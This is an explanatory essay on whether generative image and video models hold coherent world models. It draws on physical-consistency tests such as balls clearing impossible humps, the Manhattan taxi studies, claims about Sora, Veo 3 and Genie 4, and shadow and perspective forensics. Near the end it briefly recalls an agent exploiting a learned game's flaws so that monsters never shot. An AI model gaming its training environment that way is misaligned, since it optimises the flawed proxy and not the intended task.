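# Do generative image and video models hold coherent world models? The evidence from physical-consistency tests

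## What a world model is, and when a physical error counts against one

Generative image and video models are neural networks that produce pictures or short clips from a written prompt, a starting image or both. The results can look like photographs or film, and researchers have begun to use video generators as stand-ins for the physical world, for example to plan a robot's movements or to test the software that controls it. How far researchers can rely on them for this depends on what the networks have learned. They may have some internal representation of the scenes they draw, or they may have learned only surface statistics, which are regularities in how images and videos look that a network can reproduce without representing the scene itself.

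A clip from October 2026 shows that motion can look natural and still be physically impossible. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the video model MiniMax-H3 a first frame with a ball at the start of a track and a hump further along that rose higher than the ball's starting point. The prompt said only that the ball moves along the track under gravity. In the clip, the ball rolls down, climbs the hump and carries on over the top. In a simulation of the same scene it turns back, because a rolling ball gets its speed from the height it has lost and runs out of speed before it can climb higher than it began. MiniMax-H3 sent the ball over the hump with every random seed that Li and colleagues tried, and across nine current models the balls cleared 43 of 49 such barriers.

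The model may well contain nothing that represents the ball's height and speed. But an error can also enter at stages of producing the clip that have nothing to do with whether the network represents the scene. So when does an impossible picture count against a world model, and how heavily?

### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe research communities that use the term differently and work in near isolation from one another. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

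Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves mean a representation of the scene. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. If one can read the robot's place on a floor plan from the network's internal activations, and the motor commands depend on that place, the network uses a world model of the room. In symbols, let α be the process that turns the world W into input (here, the camera) and f₁ the part of the network that turns input into activations. The activations contain a world model if a function g, applied to them, gives the same answer as a function φ applied to the world directly:

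φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could extract almost anything. There must also be no equally simple function that gives the same answer from the raw input, so that the network isn't credited with what is already in its data. The definition doesn't require predicting the future, so a network that represents only the present state of the room qualifies.

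In much of the older literature, a world model is a predictor of what happens next. Zidan and colleagues trace this usage to an early proposal by Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module for predicting its next inputs from past inputs and actions. If a predictor responds to chosen actions and can run for many steps, an agent can use it as a simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent could train inside such a learned environment and then perform the real task. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) follows the term from there to "world simulator", a label that now also covers passive video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. The label is generous by the standard of engineering simulators, since *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, finds that current world models fall markedly short of a rigorous simulator.

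A system can be a world model in one of these senses and not in another. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in Go and chess by predicting only the quantities it needed for planning, without ever reconstructing an image. A video generator does produce images, and the dispute is over how it produces them internally. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes every video generator as an implicit world model plus a renderer, but this assumes that the generator contains a world model, which is what tests of physical consistency are meant to find out. For the ball on the track, the useful sense combines representation with use. The network has internal states that stand for the state of the scene, and it uses them to work out what the scene looks like or what happens next.

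### Coherence, and a model of Manhattan

A network could represent a scene badly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how badly without examining the network's internals. They considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A coherent model of such a world meets two conditions, which they call compression and distinction. Compression means that the model continues two histories alike if they end in the same state, because they then have the same possible futures. Distinction means that it continues them differently somewhere if they end in different states, because at least one possible future must then differ.

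In their best-known test, they generated turn-by-turn routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, then trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with some noise, and one from random walks through the street grid. All three looked excellent at first. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations, correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

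The compression scores were very different, at 0.10 and 0.05 for the two shortest-path models and 0.50 for the random-walk model, where a perfect map would score 1. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether a few wrong turns could explain these flaws, they corrupted routes from the true map at the same error rate, and the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan. The shortest-path model was also brittle. It completed 99 percent of its routes validly without detours, 69 percent when random detours replaced 1 percent of its turns, and none when they replaced half.

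Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk model. For the previous two years, the natural interpretation had been that the models had no proper map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. The model also encoded the streets. When they injected the code for an intersection and fed in a move, the code for the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77 percent of streets. They also used interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations, to move the taxi's encoded position, and the next turn usually changed to suit the new location.

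The model failed because it lost the taxi's position on this map. The codes for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, and when the signal for the true location weakens, the signal for another intersection can replace it. This was likely on the routes used to reconstruct the map, which started a median of 32 moves from the destination, while training rides started 9 moves away. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined for compression, the activations placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection, but the model still failed the test on 94 pairs. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of the shortfall remained.

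This partly corrects the original study. In the two shortest-path models, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13 and 17 percent of intersections that reliably, so those models' poor scores seem to reflect a poor map. The behavioural test ranked the three models in roughly the right order, but it could not distinguish a bad map from a good map used badly. Training affects both the map and how well a model uses it, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the same routes with a different training objective.

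### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The taxi model outputs one turn at a time. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video remains. Errors can arise at more points in this process.

Most of the computation happens on a compressed form of the image, called the latent. A separate network, the autoencoder, produces the latent and later turns it back into pixels. *oboro* (2025) explains that the Stable Diffusion family of image models compresses a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

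During training, the generator receives latents of real clips mixed with random noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, give the recipe for the open video model Wan2.1. If x₀ is pure noise and x₁ the latent of a real clip, the mixture at stage t (between 0 and 1) is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The network receives this mixture, the value of t and an encoded description of the clip, and predicts the difference x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise toward the clip. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. The formula has no terms for objects, depth or gravity, so if the network learns to represent them, it is because doing so helps it remove noise.

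To make a new clip, the program generates noise from a random seed and uses the network to estimate the direction toward a clean clip. It takes a small step in that direction, then repeats the process. Li, Wang and colleagues used 50 steps. The encoded prompt influences every step. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into frames.

Wan2.1 generates all the frames of a video together, rather than computing each frame from the one before as a physics simulator would, so any law of motion has to emerge as consistency among frames. Li, Wang and colleagues observed this process with a bouncing basketball. In the first few denoising steps, each frame held several candidate positions for the ball, and by about the fifth step only one remained. In some frames the position settled early, which pulled the ball in neighbouring frames toward the same spot, even where that left it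 hanging in the air.

### How a good model could still draw something impossible

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and warns that a single test, passed or failed, does not prove whether a capacity is present. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary factors" for whatever lowers performance without being part of the competence under test, and diffusion generators have many of them.

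One obvious source of physical errors is the training footage. Internet video includes cartoons, edited clips, slow motion and time-lapse, and a generator that learned it faithfully would sometimes produce all of them. NVIDIA removed animation and video game footage from the training data for its Cosmos models because of the risk of unrealistic dynamics, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). Speed is harder to filter. *The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training pipelines include slow motion and time-lapse without labels, so the step between frames doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time. A clip in which a person drops onto a bed too slowly might therefore be an accurate imitation of slow-motion film.

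Prompts leave out details that a generator has to fill in. Li, Wang and colleagues scored Wan2.1 on 343 prompts about interacting materials. Rewriting the prompts in more detail raised the score for physical common sense from 29 to 44 percent. The researchers attribute most of the gain to better instruction-following, which suggests that some apparent physics errors were errors in interpreting the prompt.

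The autoencoder discards detail that no later step can restore. *One-Step Diffusion Model for Image Motion-Deblurring* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder could not reproduce sharp photographs accurately even with no generation involved. This loss could well explain an error in a thin shadow or a small reflection, but it is a weak explanation for an error in the path of a ball that crosses half the frame. *Enhancing Video Physical Consistency via Role-aware Joint Training and Modality-decoupled Denoising* (2026) passed colour-coded maps of motion through Wan's autoencoder, and the directions and paths survived. Encoding and decoding a real film of the event can test whether the autoencoder is at fault.

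Physical errors also depend partly on chance. With one prompt for a falling basketball, Wan2.1 produced an acceptable bounce from one seed, while three others gave a ball that bounced in mid-air, floated or froze. A single clip is therefore weak evidence of what a model usually does. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses this variation by steering generation toward clips that a second model rates as plausible. But randomness only partly excuses a generator that produces impossible bounces three times out of four, because such a generator puts a lot of probability on them.

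Finally, the network may hold information that never reaches the picture, as the taxi model held a street map it did not reliably use. Video models show signs of this. Li, Wang and colleagues changed how steeply Wan2.1's attention falls off with distance in the frame during the first five steps of generation, and its physics score rose from 29 to 40 percent. They did not retrain the model, so it already had what it needed for the extra successes. *Proprio* (2026) uses a frozen generator's own denoising error to judge how plausible its clips are.

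### How a system without one could pass

Correct output doesn't prove that a system has a world model, because it could come from memorized examples. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. Few people would call that table a model of the game. A video generator trained on enough clips of falling cups could similarly produce a correct video of a falling cup by drawing on clips it had memorized.

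Some tests are also too easy. Vafa and colleagues (the taxi study) describe a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are almost never full.

A model can even predict accurately in new situations while relying on the wrong principle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. The law implied by those forces made no physical sense and changed with the data they used. The taxi case is a reason for some caution,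 since this result is also a judgement from behaviour, but it does show that accurate forecasts do not guarantee that a model has learned Newton's laws.

The ball on the track is a case where a visual cue does much of the work. In the *Motion Without State* clips, balls do speed up and slow down with the undulations of a track, which looks like physics. But in eight of the nine models the ball was fastest before it reached the bottom of a dip, 15 to 41 degrees early if one full wave of the track counts as 360. A ball that conserves energy is fastest at the bottom, where it has lost the most height. One that merely matches its speed to the slope under it would peak a quarter of a wave early. The generated balls fell between the two, and Li and colleagues could imitate them with the rule

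dv/dt = −g·h′(s) − b(v − v꜀)

Here v is the ball's speed, g the strength of gravity, h′(s) the slope at its position and v꜀ a preferred cruising speed. When b is zero, the rule is ordinary mechanics. As b grows, the effect of the ball's past motion fades faster and its speed drifts back to v꜀. The fitted memory times for undulating tracks ran from 0.07 to 0.74 seconds. Such a rule is nearly right on gentle tracks, but it lets a ball over a hump it should not clear, because it does not account for the height already lost.

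The prompt can also supply the answer. In a different scene, where a ball bounces off paddles above a tray, the ball reached the tray in 98 to 100 percent of clips from six of seven models when the prompt named the tray. With a neutral prompt, that rate fell by 33 to 96 percentage points across the models. Scoring clips one at a time can also miss a failure altogether, because a model may produce the same convincing video for two scenes with opposite futures, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Flip Test*.

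### Weighing an error

How much an error should count depends on how often a coherent system would make it compared with an incoherent one. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that a generator's world model is coherent.

| Invented test | Error rate if coherent | Error rate if incoherent | Belief in coherence after an error | After a pass |
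|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test, many other causes of error | 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |
| Controlled test | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Test with a telltale visual cue | 5% | 50% | 9% | 66% |

In the loose test, a coherent system makes an error 60 percent of the time and an incoherent one 95 percent, so an error lowers belief that the system is coherent from 50 percent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39 percent. Even a flagrantly impossible picture may therefore be only weak evidence of incoherence. In the controlled test, the error rates are 5 and 90 percent, so belief falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 percent. An error is stronger evidence in the controlled test mainly because a coherent system would rarely make one there, while the incoherent system's error rate is almost the same in both tests.

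As the last column shows, passing a loose test can be good evidence that a model has a world model, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. If a test contains a cue that reveals the answer, a pass is weaker evidence for a world model, but an error is still nearly as strong evidence against one.

Repeated failures on a loose test add little evidence against a world model if they share a cause. If a generator would fail 60 percent of the time with a world model and 95 percent of the time without one, ten independent failures would lower the probability that it has one from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the same vague prompt or kind of training footage caused all ten, they are close to a single observation.

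Controls move a test from the first row toward the second. Each removes a reason why a coherent system might have failed, as the test with the ball on the track shows. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because MiniMax-H3 made the error with every seed. Slow-motion footage cannot explain the crossing, because playing a film slowly does not change how high a ball climbs. It also does not explain the odd timing on the undulating tracks, since a slowed film of a real ball still shows it moving fastest at the bottom of the dip. The patterns persisted when Li and colleagues built real versions of their scenes and used photographs of them as first frames, which makes it less likely that the models were treating a computer-drawn scene as a cartoon. Li and colleagues also ran the simulator's output through the tracking software they used on the generated clips, so measurement error is an unlikely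 explanation.

We can't know the true rates for this experiment, but it belongs much nearer the second row of the table than the first. All of these controls leave open one explanation, that the network might represent the ball's height and speed but fail to use them when it generates the clip. More clips couldn't settle this, because the taxi model's routes looked just as incoherent when judged by output alone. Settling it would require doing what Beckmann and colleagues did with the street map: finding the quantity in the activations, changing it, and seeing whether the ball turns back.

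## From Sora to Genie 4: the claim that video generators simulate the world

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of video from a written prompt. The accompanying technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), argued that training ever larger video models was a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

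### What OpenAI claimed for Sora

Sora was a diffusion model built on a transformer, with no built-in treatment of objects or three-dimensional space. OpenAI reported that it had still developed several abilities, which the company called "purely phenomena of scale". People and scenery kept a consistent spatial arrangement as the camera moved. People and objects often persisted while hidden or out of frame. Some actions left lasting marks, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas or a bite taken out of a burger. A prompt that mentioned Minecraft produced the game's world and a player moving through it.

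OpenAI also admitted failures. Sora did not model shattering glass accurately, objects appeared from nowhere, and long clips lost coherence. Eating did not always change the food, so the burger clip shows a success that Sora could not reliably repeat.

The evidence consisted of selected clips, with no success rates. To support the claim about scale, OpenAI showed that samples from the same prompts and random seeds improved markedly over successive stages of training. But a model that learned only surface statistics would also produce better-looking video with more training. Even the selected clips had flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, which asked whether Sora had learned a world model at all, pointed out that in a clip of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup, the rim left the frame as the camera moved and then rose out of the waves.

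An agent could not use the first Sora as a simulator, because the model took a prompt and returned a finished clip. The listed abilities are more relevant to whether Sora represented the scene. Object permanence is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Information about a hidden person has to survive somewhere, but a transformer that processes many frames together can copy the person's appearance from the frames before they disappear to the frames after they return, without tracking where they are in between.

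OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) claimed more specifically that when a basketball player missed a shot in Sora 2, the ball would rebound off the backboard. In earlier, "overoptimistic" models, the ball might jump to the hoop to satisfy the prompt. OpenAI added that Sora 2's mistakes frequently appeared to be those of an "internal agent" that the model was implicitly modelling. This claim about representation allows some errors to count as successes, so a fair test would count mistakes a player could make, such as missing a shot, separately from the generator's physical errors, such as a ball passing through a solid rim.

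In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and API, and the app closed on April 26. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. In October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was considering bringing it back. These decisions are not evidence for or against the claim that video generators simulate the world. OpenAI still holds that claim, and its Sora researchers have moved on to world simulation for robotics.

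### Veo 3: succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind provided more systematic evidence in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks and generated 12 clips per task. They measured performance on seven further tasks with much larger samples, for a total of 18,384 videos. "Zero-shot" means they did not train the model for any of the tasks. They argue that Veo 3 perceives, models and manipulates the visual world, and shows early forms of visual reasoning, such as solving mazes. They infer what the model represents from the videos it generates.

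Several of the 62 tasks concern physics or optics. The researchers judged the clips themselves.

| Task | Clips judged correct, of 12 |
|---|---|
| A mirrored ball rolls through a room and the reflection stays upright | 100% |
| A glass ball rolls through a room and the view through it is inverted | 92% |
| A hand lets go of a rock (buoyancy) | 83% |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 67% |
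| A hand lets go of a bottle cap (buoyancy) | 58% |
| Objects fall on Earth | 50% |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 50% |
| A Bunsen burner is lit under a material | 25% |

There were plain failures too. A dropped glass landed unbroken and then righted itself. Two colliding objects paused on contact and then moved together as if an invisible force were pushing them.

Wiedemer and colleagues read the rates in two ways. Any rate above zero suggests that the model has the ability to solve the task, and a rate near one means that it solves the task reliably, whatever the random seed. For some of the measured tasks they report "pass@10", the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

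pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5 by 5 mazes at least once in ten tries (a measure called pass@10), compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 could reach 78 percent with a success rate of only about 14 percent per try. Random guessing can also score well on pass@10. In another task, the model had to separate out the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine, and the researchers checked the count. Guessing the number at random would score 69 percent, so Veo 3's best score of 93 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

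Whether one success shows an ability depends on how easily luck could produce it. A random scribble rarely gets through a maze without crossing a wall, but a released object mostly either floats or sinks, so a generator whose output didn't depend on the object would still get some clips right. It would make the bottle cap and the rock float equally often, so its success rates for the two would add up to no more than 100 percent. Veo 3's add up to 141 percent, so the object apparently made a difference, although 12 clips each is a small sample. That difference could still come from surface statistics, since bottle caps and rocks look nothing alike and footage of each in water is common.

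A simulator has to be reliable because a robot that consults it doesn't already know the right answer, so it can't generate ten clips and pick the correct one. Errors also accumulate. A generator that gets each step right 90 percent of the time gets ten steps in a row right only 35 percent of the time. Twelve clips are too few to establish 90 percent reliability, since even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 76 percent. Wiedemer and colleagues used larger samples for seven tasks, but none of these tested physics, which they left to existing benchmarks.

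The researchers who tested Veo 3 treat their low scores as a lower bound on what it can do, because performance depends heavily on the prompt. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern of random coloured cells, success ranged from 4 to 68 percent across ten wordings of the same request. This is a good reason not to read much into a failure with one prompt, but a model that succeeds only occasionally is still unreliable.

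It is also unclear which part of the system solves the tasks. Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before passing it to Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved some tasks, such as the Sudoku. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image. They report no such check for the physics tasks, where the language model seems more likely to have supplied the answer, because any current language model can write that a rock sinks.

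### Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2

The systems of late 2026 come closer to the older meaning of "simulator", because a user can act inside them. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. A user moves through a generated scene with a keyboard and mouse and changes it with typed instructions while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes worlds in which objects collide, water flows and events follow plausible chains of cause and effect. It thus presents the system as an interactive simulator. Press coverage has tended to add the stronger claim about representation. For example, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that world models build an internal simulation of the environment.

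Google DeepMind's page presents recordings of real sessions, shortened and labelled as illustrative. They show that the system responds to input in real time, which the first Sora could not do, but not how often it simulates collisions correctly. Google DeepMind also lists limits that bear on the claim that the system simulates the world: visual details and object permanence can drift, especially in longer sessions or as the user moves around, and a session lasts about a minute.

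Genie 4 also combines several models. One Gemini model anchors the appearance and behaviour of the scene, and others supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent. If a vase stays broken after the user looks away, the video network may have represented the broken vase, or a language model may have recorded that it was broken. The user sees the same result either way, so the vase staying broken doesn't by itself show what video training taught the network.

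*Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), from the video-generator company Runway, presents an interactive system controlled through a structured prompt that describes part of the world explicitly. One part of the prompt covers what persists, including the scene, the characters and the "laws" that govern behaviour. Another is a timed list of events. Runway started with a video model that generates a whole clip at once and fine-tuned it to follow this format. It then trained the model further to generate video in sequence, so that each new stretch can respond to what the user has just done. Like Google DeepMind, Runway claims real-time simulation and illustrates it with recorded sessions.

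One of Runway's examples, a street corner in the rain, includes a law that reads in part, "Gravity behaves like Earth, causing leaves to lie flat on the wet pavement." This sentence states both a physical principle and its consequence, so if the leaves lie flat, the model may only have followed an instruction. A better test would state only the principle and check whether the video shows the right consequence.

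### Does predicting video require modelling its causes?

All these claims share an argument that does not depend on any particular clip. What happens next in a video depends on facts that a single frame does not show, such as how fast a ball is moving or what is behind a door. A network has to infer those facts to predict video well across a huge variety of scenes. Memorizing every case would take too much capacity, so at some point the most efficient way to reduce the error is to represent the scene and the rules by which it changes. On this view, the early models failed because they had not finished learning to do this.

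The main weakness of the argument is the word "well". Training rewards a low average error, and errors in physics can add very little to that average. Suppose a ball 40 pixels wide crosses a frame of 1280 by 720. The ball covers about 0.14 percent of the picture, so drawing it in the wrong place affects less than 0.3 percent of the pixels, whereas getting the grass wrong might affect half of them. A network may still learn where the ball should go, since small errors are worth reducing once the large ones are gone. But the difference suggests that it will learn appearance first, and that training will do little to improve a rule that is nearly right in ordinary footage. One example is the rule that ties a ball's speed to the slope beneath it, since few videos contain a hump higher than the starting point.

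Diffusion training weakens the argument further, because the noisy clip that the network cleans up includes the later frames. When the noise is light, the ball's position is still faintly visible in every frame, and the network can sharpen what is there. The network has to work out the ball's path only when the noise is heavy, which means that much of the training does not involve predicting the future.

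Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case against learning about the world by generating video. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision. No one can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a model that has to draw the leaves uses capacity on them. He proposed that a network should instead predict an abstract representation of what comes next, which can leave out such details. Meta's V-JEPA models follow this design. When Sora appeared, LeCun added that a generator needs to produce only one of the very many plausible videos for a prompt, which is much easier than predicting what a particular action will cause.

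Working on latents instead of pixels does not answer the first objection, because the latents must still encode the leaves that appear in the finished picture. But that objection is mostly about efficiency, and an inefficient way of learning physics might still work with enough data and computing power. LeCun's point about evidence is harder to answer, and it applies to every demonstration clip described above.

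### Renderers, simulators and usefulness

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, published in June 2026 by World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li, offers a way to sort the competing claims by what a model outputs. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, and aims for visual fidelity without explicitly representing three-dimensional structure. A simulator outputs the state of the world as a physically faithful description that a program can compute with. A planner outputs actions. According to besthub.dev's *Fei‑Fei Li's Three‑Category World Model Taxonomy*, Li counts Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, and one of World Labs' own models as renderers.

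By that standard Sora and Genie 4 are also renderers, whatever their makers call them. An engineer can read the speed of a ball directly from a simulator, but has to estimate it from a renderer's picture. But Li sorts systems by their output, not by how they compute it. A network that outputs only pixels might still have a world model, if it computes those pixels from an internal description of the scene.

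A video generator can help train robots and driverless cars even if it gets the physics wrong, and some developers would say that whether it simulates the world hardly matters if the product works. NVIDIA's Cosmos models and the Waymo World Model apply the idea of a learned world to robotics and driverless cars, and Google DeepMind is trying Genie 4 with robots. If a robot trained in generated scenes does better in a real kitchen, the generator has got something right, but it may not be the physics. Generated scenes vary in lighting, clutter and camera angle, and that variety alone can make a robot's vision more reliable. Likewise, a car trained on generated rain may learn to spot pedestrians through a wet windscreen even if the generator gets the skidding distance wrong. To separate the effects of appearance and physics, researchers could train a second robot on scenes that look the same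 but have the wrong dynamics. If it does just as well, the benefit came from appearance.

A generator used to test a robot has to meet a higher standard than one used for training, because bad plans must fail in it as they would in reality. In Google DeepMind's robotics example, a separate Gemini model writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene runs. A generator that altered events to fit the prompt, as Sora did, would show the gripper lifting a cup that it could not really hold. Some models still do this, as with the ball that nearly always reached the tray when the prompt mentioned a tray. An agent that learns inside a generator can also exploit the generator's mistakes. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of a video game, an agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting.

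Even good test results would apply only to the range of situations tested. The Manhattan taxi model broke down once detours became frequent, and a robot in training spends much of its time doing things that people rarely film.

### What the claim predicts

If a generator computes its frames from the state of a scene, its output should be consistent in ways the prompt didn't specify. In an image lit by one lamp, the shadows should all point back to that lamp. A ball that rolls behind a wall should come out at a time that fits its speed going in, which is harder to get right than keeping its colour the same. If air resistance is small, the height and duration of a fall should imply the same gravity for a coin as for a brick.

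If a video generator simulates the world, repainting a ball or rewording the prompt should also leave the ball's path unchanged, while raising a barrier by a centimetre may have to reverse it. A generator that relies on surface statistics would tend to do the opposite, because a new colour or phrase can change which training examples are most similar to the picture far more than a centimetre does.

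If OpenAI's original claim about scale is right, errors in physics should shrink as models grow, on scenes that are rare in the training footage as well as on common ones. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2 on mazes is encouraging, but mazes don't test mechanics, and the two models may differ in more than size. The models that sent balls over barriers they should not have been able to clear date from more than two years after the Sora report. To test whether scale helps, researchers would have to run the same track through small and large versions of one model, trained on the same footage.

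## Vanishing points, shadows and mirrors in generated images

Just as shadows should lead back to a single lamp, the floor and furniture should appear in perspective from a single viewpoint. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that he and his colleagues first developed tests for both to catch photographs doctored in Photoshop. The tests for perspective, shadows and mirrors all use the same piece of geometry.

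### Why the lines have to meet

A camera at the origin with focal length f records the point (X, Y, Z) at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the image, where X is the distance to the side, Y is the height and Z is the distance in front of the lens. Dividing by Z makes distant things look small.

Now take a straight line in the scene, such as the joint between two rows of floor tiles. It starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). A point at distance t along it appears in the image at

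( f(X₀ + ta)/(Z₀ + tc), f(Y₀ + tb)/(Z₀ + tc) )

As t grows, the starting point matters less and less, and the position approaches

(fa/c, fb/c)

This vanishing point depends on the line's direction but not on where the line starts, so parallel lines on the floor, a worktop and the ceiling all converge at the same point. If c is zero, the lines run parallel to the camera's sensor and stay parallel in the picture.

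Shadows follow the same rule because light travels in straight lines. The corner of a box, the shadow of that corner and the lamp all lie on one line in space, and a camera keeps straight lines straight, apart from lens distortion. A line drawn on the photograph from the corner's shadow through the corner must therefore pass through the lamp's position in the image, even if that position is outside the frame. The lines for every other corner and object must pass through the same point. The test works for a desk lamp or the sun, and for shadows on any surface. If the light is behind the camera, the analyst extends the lines the other way, from the object through its shadow. The test assumes a single dominant light, so that each object casts only one shadow.

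A line from any point to its reflection in a flat mirror crosses the glass at a right angle. These lines are parallel in space, so in a photograph they converge on a vanishing point, as the tile joints do.

Two lines in a picture nearly always cross somewhere, so a single set of lines is a test only if it has three or more. Lines marked by hand never cross at exactly one point, and Farid therefore looks for the point v that lies closest to all of them. Let pᵢ be a point on line i and nᵢ a vector of length 1 at right angles to that line. The distance from v to the line is then |nᵢᵀ(v − pᵢ)|, and the point with the smallest sum of squared distances is

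v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

If the lines still miss this point by much more than the marking error, they do not share a vanishing point.

### A kitchen measured in pixels

Suppose a generated kitchen is 1,000 pixels wide, with positions measured across and down from the top left corner. One floor joint runs from (0, 600) to (400, 350) and another from (1000, 600) to (600, 350). The two lines meet at (500, 287.5) when extended. The two long edges of a counter run from (0, 400) to (300, 325) and from (1000, 420) to (700, 330), and they meet near (509, 273) when extended. If the counter is parallel to the floor joints, the two meeting points should coincide, but the counter's is about 15 pixels higher.

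Marking errors are too small to explain the 15-pixel vertical gap. Extending a line beyond the marked points magnifies these errors, but even if every mark were one pixel too high or too low, in the worst combination of directions, the floor's vanishing point would move up or down by 1.5 pixels and the counter's by 2.3. Together, these shifts account for less than 4 of the 15 pixels. The same errors could produce a horizontal gap of 11 pixels, so they could explain the 9-pixel one. The least-squares point for all four lines is roughly (502, 279), which is between 4 and 9 pixels from the lines.

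If the counter stood at an angle to the tiles, its vanishing point would move sideways but not up. For a camera that points straight ahead and does not lean to one side, every horizontal line has b = 0, so fb/c is zero. Pointing the camera up or down shifts all these vanishing points by the same amount, so they stay on one level line, the horizon, which in this picture is 287.5 pixels from the top. A horizontal counter with parallel edges therefore cannot have its vanishing point at 273, however it is turned. The picture could still show a real kitchen if the counter sloped or tapered, but few people would describe the kitchen that way.

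### DALL-E 2 in 2022

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied these tests to DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest image model. He asked it for kitchens with tiled floors and analysed 25 of the results. In every one, the lines of the floor met correctly to within a few pixels, but the counter's vanishing point was not on the horizon set by the floor. He could draw that horizon without assuming a level camera because the tiles gave him vanishing points in two directions.

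Farid then generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a sidewalk on a sunny day. The shadows looked convincing at first glance, but they were not consistent with a single light source in any of the pictures. When he changed the prompt to a cloudy day, the shadows disappeared, so the model had at least associated shadows with sunny weather. The last 25 pictures were of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror. In all but three, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene, and two that looked reasonable failed when he drew the lines.

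Farid describes the perspective and shadows as locally consistent but globally inconsistent. A network could learn from the many photographs of repeating patterns, such as tiled floors, how they shrink with distance. But nothing in the floor's pattern connects it to the counter, and the two have to agree only because the same camera photographed both. One would expect a model to get each surface right and the relation between them wrong if it had learned how floors look and how counters look without working out both from one viewpoint.

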